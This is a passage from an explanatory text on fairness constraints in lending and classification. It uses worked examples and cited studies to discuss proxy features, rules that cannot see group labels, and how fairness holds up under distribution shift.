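Because of the lottery, the lender rejects about a quarter of the good payers in A whom it would have approved using the score alone. In general, the lender can achieve only the pairs of rates that are possible with every group's score, so the group with the least informative score sets the limit. The paper presents this as an incentive to collect better data on that group.

### Labels in training but not in use

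A lender may have group labels for past applicants but be barred from using them in lending decisions. A common compromise is to use the labels to enforce a fairness constraint during training, but give the model only the other features as inputs. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that this is less accurate than openly setting a separate threshold for each group, and worse for some of the people it is meant to help.

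A small example shows the loss in accuracy. A lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and can make 100 loans. Steady jobs are held by 70 applicants in group A and 40 in group B. In both groups, 80% of people with a steady job repay, as do 20% of those without one.

Suppose the lender sees only whether an applicant has a job, and approves a share u of applicants with jobs and a share v of those without. Its approval rates are 0.7u + 0.3v for A and 0.4u + 0.6v for B. The gap is 0.3(u − v), which is zero only if u = v. The lender can therefore achieve exact parity only by ignoring job status, in which case 53% of the people it approves will repay, the same as in the whole pool.

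If the model also has the group label as an input, it can approve 50 of the 70 people in group A with jobs, of whom 40 repay. In group B, it can approve all 40 people with jobs, of whom 32 repay, and 10 people without jobs, of whom 2 repay. In total, 74 of the 100 people approved repay.

| Rule for approving 100 of 200 | Approved in A / B | Approved applicants who repay |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint, sees job | 64 / 36 | 80% |
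| Parity, sees job | 50 / 50 | 53% |
| Parity, sees job and group | 50 / 50 | 74% |
| Parity, sees job and store card | 50 / 50 | 71% |

The last row adds a feature for whether someone holds a certain store's loyalty card. Suppose 20% of A and 80% of B hold the card, and that within each group it is unrelated to jobs and repayment. The best rule that ignores the group approves all 46 people with a job and a card, 39 of the 64 with a job and no card, and 15 of the 54 with a card and no job. Adding the card recovers most of the lost accuracy because people with one are more likely to belong to B than people without one.

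The rule can also harm members of B. Eight have a job but no card, and the lender refuses about three of these while approving people without jobs. Lipton and colleagues warn that such training gives developers an incentive to add features that predict the group but not the outcome.

One illustration uses simulated hiring data in which past employers considered only work experience. On average, women had 5 years of experience and men had 11, and women had longer hair. A model trained for parity without sex as an input nearly equalised hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and was 74% accurate, compared with 96% for the unconstrained model.

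The effect is milder on real data. Lipton and colleagues took about 9,000 applications to an American master's programme and simulated past bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to rejections. The other features predicted sex only slightly better than chance. When the researchers added the constraint, the model newly rejected 43 people, five of them women. Women's admission rate rose from 71.4% to 77.6% of men's. With group thresholds, this ratio was 78.3% at the same accuracy, and close to 100% with a loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy.

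Lipton and colleagues also prove that group thresholds are at least as accurate as any rule that ignores the group and has the same approval rate in each group. If a lender must approve 50 people from each group, it should approve the 50 most likely to repay in each. The proof assumes that the lender knows these probabilities exactly, which is hardest for a small group.

For American lenders, openly race-based thresholds would usually count as disparate treatment, however accurate they are. A rule that ignores race technically complies with the ban on disparate treatment, but Lipton and colleagues argue that it should be no less suspect when the other features reveal race almost completely. The same question arises under the CFPB's 2026 wording on intentional proxies.

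### How a rule can correct for a group it cannot see

A simpler approach is to use the store card to guess each applicant's group and apply that group's threshold. Suppose the lender guesses that everyone with a card belongs to B and uses the rule from the third row of the table. It approves 55% of A and 46% of B, so a 9-point gap remains. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, report that such substitution generally fails to achieve parity. They add that a guess can help as an extra input, but only if it carries information that the other features lack, which rules out a guess computed from those same features.

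The rule in the last row of the table does better because it accounts for how likely each applicant is to belong to each group. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, derive the most accurate rule of this kind for several fairness constraints. For demographic parity, it approves an applicant with features x when

P(Y = 1 | x) > ½ + (λ/2) × [P(A | x)/P(A) − P(B | x)/P(B)].

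The bracket is positive for people who look like members of A, so they face a higher bar, and λ is set just large enough to bring the gap within the tolerance. When the lender sees only jobs, 64% of people with a job belong to A, and the bracket is 0.55 for people with a job and −0.67 for those without. With λ = 1, the bar is 77% for people with a job and 17% for those without. People with a job repay 80% of the time and those without repay 20% of the time, so everyone clears the bar and the decision doesn't depend on the job, as the algebra required.

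Parity requires λ to be at least 0.9 here. If the lender sees the group, the bracket is +2 or −2, and λ = 0.3 is enough. Hou and Zhang show that this difference can be much larger. For equal opportunity, λ never exceeds 1 when the rule can use the group label. When it can't, λ grows in proportion to 1/α for some populations, where α is the permitted gap. A large λ also magnifies errors in estimating group membership, so a strict constraint needs more labelled training data if the label won't be available at prediction time.

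Hou and Zhang's algorithm chooses λ on separate labelled data and targets a gap smaller than the permitted one to allow for sampling error. In simulations with 1,000 training and 1,000 calibration records, they permitted an 8-point gap in true-positive rates, and the finished rule made predictions without the group label. The table gives results over 100 runs. The best possible rule had an error rate of 26.3%.

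| Method | Average gap | Gap in the 95th-percentile run | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and Zhang | 4.3 points | 9.1 points | 31.2% |
| Fair plug-in rule | 9.7 points | 20.2 points | 27.2% |
| Modification with bias scores | 8.2 points | 15.7 points | 27.8% |

The two older methods keep the gap near the limit on average, so a lender that trains one model has roughly an even chance of exceeding the limit. Hou and Zhang's method makes this unlikely but lowers accuracy by 3 to 4 points. Their formal guarantee holds for any data distribution, but its constants are so large that a 5-point tolerance would require more than 200 million good payers in each group. The experiments therefore used a smaller safety margin that the theorem doesn't cover.

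The same problem arises when the model predicts a number, such as a salary, instead of a yes or no. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove that the best prediction under parity depends on both the ordinary prediction and an estimate of the person's group. It can reverse the order of two people in the same group, which the best rule with access to the group never does. For yes-or-no decisions in some populations, the best rule can reject an applicant when the lender is lenient but approve the same applicant when the lender becomes stricter.

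Generali Lince and colleagues extend this theory to approximate parity. Their method pairs people who look like members of one group with people who look like members of the other, then moves their predictions closer together. Suppose the groups are equally large, group membership is known, and a pair has predictions of 70 and 50. One version of the method's penalty, at strength 1, moves them to 62 and 58. When group membership is hidden, the prediction moves further for the person whose features indicate it more clearly.

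The other version of the penalty gives both people 60 if their predictions are close enough, and otherwise leaves the predictions unchanged. It therefore achieves parity for some people but leaves the widest differences in place. A lender choosing between the two penalties is deciding about fairness as well as computation.

### When a constraint survives a change of domain

Suppose the lender is allowed to use group membership and applies its parity rule in a second city. In group A, the rule approves five in seven people with steady jobs and no one else. In group B, it approves everyone with a steady job and one in six of the others. In the new city, 50% of A and 40% of B have steady jobs, so the lender approves 36% of A and 50% of B. The rule had no approval gap in the first city but has a 14-point gap in the second.

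Whether a constraint carries over depends on what differs between the domains and what stays the same.

| What changes | What stays the same | Parity | Equalised odds | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The size of each group | Features and outcomes within each group | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| How often each group repays | Features, given outcome and group | Can fail | Holds | Can fail |
| Features within each group | Outcomes, given features and group | Can fail | Can fail | Holds if the score is the true probability |
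| Outcomes, given features and group | Features within each group | Holds | Can fail | Can fail |

In the first row, every group's approval and error rates stay as they were. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, turn this into a definition of fairness. If π is group B's share of the population and r_A and r_B are the approval rates, the overall approval rate is

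r_A + π(r_B − r_A).

The overall approval rate stays constant as the group mix π changes if and only if r_A = r_B, which is parity. A model that approves 80% of one group and 40% of the other approves between 40% and 80% of the population, depending on the mix. The training method keeps this variation small, and its guarantee covers any mix of the groups it was trained on. The guarantee doesn't cover the second city, where the share of group A with jobs has changed.

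The guarantee also covers only the groups in the constraint. A lender that has equalised approval rates for men and women can lose that equality in a new city with more young people if most of them are women. The lender could guard against this by reweighting its training data to match each plausible age mix and requiring parity in all of them, but it would need age labels as well as sex labels.

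The second row applies to the original lender, which met equalised odds with a 12-point parity gap. If the share of B that would repay fell from 40% to 20%, the lender would approve 32% of B instead of 44%. The parity gap would double to 24 points, but equalised odds would still hold.

If the distribution of features shifts by at most γ_A in group A and γ_B in group B, measured by total variation distance, the parity gap can grow by at most γ_A + γ_B, whatever the kind of shift. In the second city, the share of group A with jobs fell by 20 points, so the gap could have reached at most 20 points.

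Knowing which row applies is difficult. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022), Schrouff and colleagues used statistical tests to identify what had changed between medical datasets, and found that some real changes were more complex than the literature often assumes. Such tests need data from the new domain, and they also need group labels there to show what has changed within each group.

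### Adapting the model to the new domain

A lender that can label a sample of applicants in the second city can choose new thresholds there. It needs only their scores and groups for parity, but for equalised odds it also has to wait to learn who repaid.

One option without new group labels is to reweight the old data. Liu and colleagues' survey of distribution shift describes importance weighting, which gives each old example a weight equal to its frequency in the new domain divided by its frequency in the old one. In the first city, 55% of applicants had steady jobs, and in the second 45% do, so people with jobs get a weight of 0.45/0.55 = 0.82 and the others get 1.22. Applying these weights to the labelled records from the first city gives an estimated gap of about 1 point in the second, but the true gap is 14 points. Reweighting assumes that a person with a job is as likely to belong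 to A as before, and the change in the job market has made that false.

Methods designed for unseen domains differ in the labels they require for training. Invariant risk minimisation needs domain labels but not group labels, and is meant to improve accuracy in the new domain. An ordinary parity constraint needs group labels and treats all the training data as one domain. Methods such as FATDM and FEDORA are meant to achieve both accuracy and fairness in the new domain, and they require training data from several known domains, with group labels. FATDM is trained to find features whose distribution, given the outcome and the group, is the same in every training domain. If that also holds in the new domain, equalised odds carries over, as in the second row of the table.

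### Evidence from faces and medical scans

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Face4FairShifts*, tested such methods on 100,000 face images from four domains: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. The methods included EIIL, the environment-inference method. They trained each method on three domains and tested it on the fourth, then averaged the results over the four choices of test domain. The task was to tell whether a face was elderly, and the groups were either men and women or Black and non-Black people.

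| Method | Accuracy, sex | Parity gap, sex | Accuracy, race | Parity gap, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL | 76.1% | 14.9 points | 69.1% | 16.9 points |
| FATDM | 81.4% | 13.3 points | 73.3% | 16.3 points |
| FEDORA | 82.2% | 12.5 points | 74.5% | 16.0 points |

The methods built for both aims beat EIIL in every column, but by less than a point on the racial gap. In a separate test that ignored domains, five fairness methods left gaps of 7.1 to 9.2 points between the sexes and 14.3 to 15.5 points between the racial groups. The gaps were larger on unseen domains than in this test, but the two tests used different methods.

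The benchmark can rank the methods, but it doesn't show that any of them is useful on an unfamiliar domain. In its test of accuracy alone, group DRO was right 88.2% of the time on the same age task, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 3.75%. Both figures can be true only if roughly 88% of the images belong to one class. A model that put every face in that class would be more accurate than any method in the table, and its parity gap would be zero.

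Medical imaging provides a more realistic test. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied models for radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology. Its data included six chest X-ray datasets from around the world. Correcting a model's reliance on demographic shortcuts reduced the gaps between groups on data like its training data. But the models that best balanced fairness and accuracy on that data often lost their advantage on data from elsewhere.

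The models that were fairest on outside data were often those whose internal features encoded the least information about patients' demographics. A hospital can measure this before sharing a model, and it needs group labels only for its own patients. Because the pattern is a tendency across many models, it can help in choosing a model but cannot guarantee that the chosen model will be fair at a particular hospital.

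### What a lender can monitor without labels

After releasing a model, a lender without group labels can still track the distribution of its applicants' features, their scores and the overall approval rate. It also learns which approved applicants repay. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to recheck fairness, because the old audit covered a different population.

If the lender knows the group mix of each region it serves, it can estimate the parity gap from regional approval rates. Plotted against B's share of applicants, the overall approval rate is a straight line whose slope is the parity gap. Suppose B makes up 20% of applicants in one region and 60% in another, and the lender approves 53.6% of applicants in the first and 48.8% in the second. The approval rate falls by 4.8 points as B's share rises by 40 points, which gives a gap of −4.8/0.4 = −12 points.

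This works only if each group's approval rate is the same in every region. In the earlier example of North and South, the slope is −33 points, but the true gap is −12. People in the two areas also differed in ways unrelated to their group, and the calculation attributes all of that difference to group membership. Estimates based on names and addresses are less crude, but they have the biases described earlier.

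Some changes cannot be detected from unlabelled data. Suppose the lender approves everyone with a steady job, and in a third city 40% of A and 70% of B have one, the reverse of the first city. The overall approval rate is still 55%, and the repayment rate among approved applicants is also the same, but the approval gap has changed from 30 points in A's favour to 30 points in B's. To detect this, the lender needs group labels for some new applicants. For a gap this large, a few dozen randomly chosen people from each group would usually be enough.
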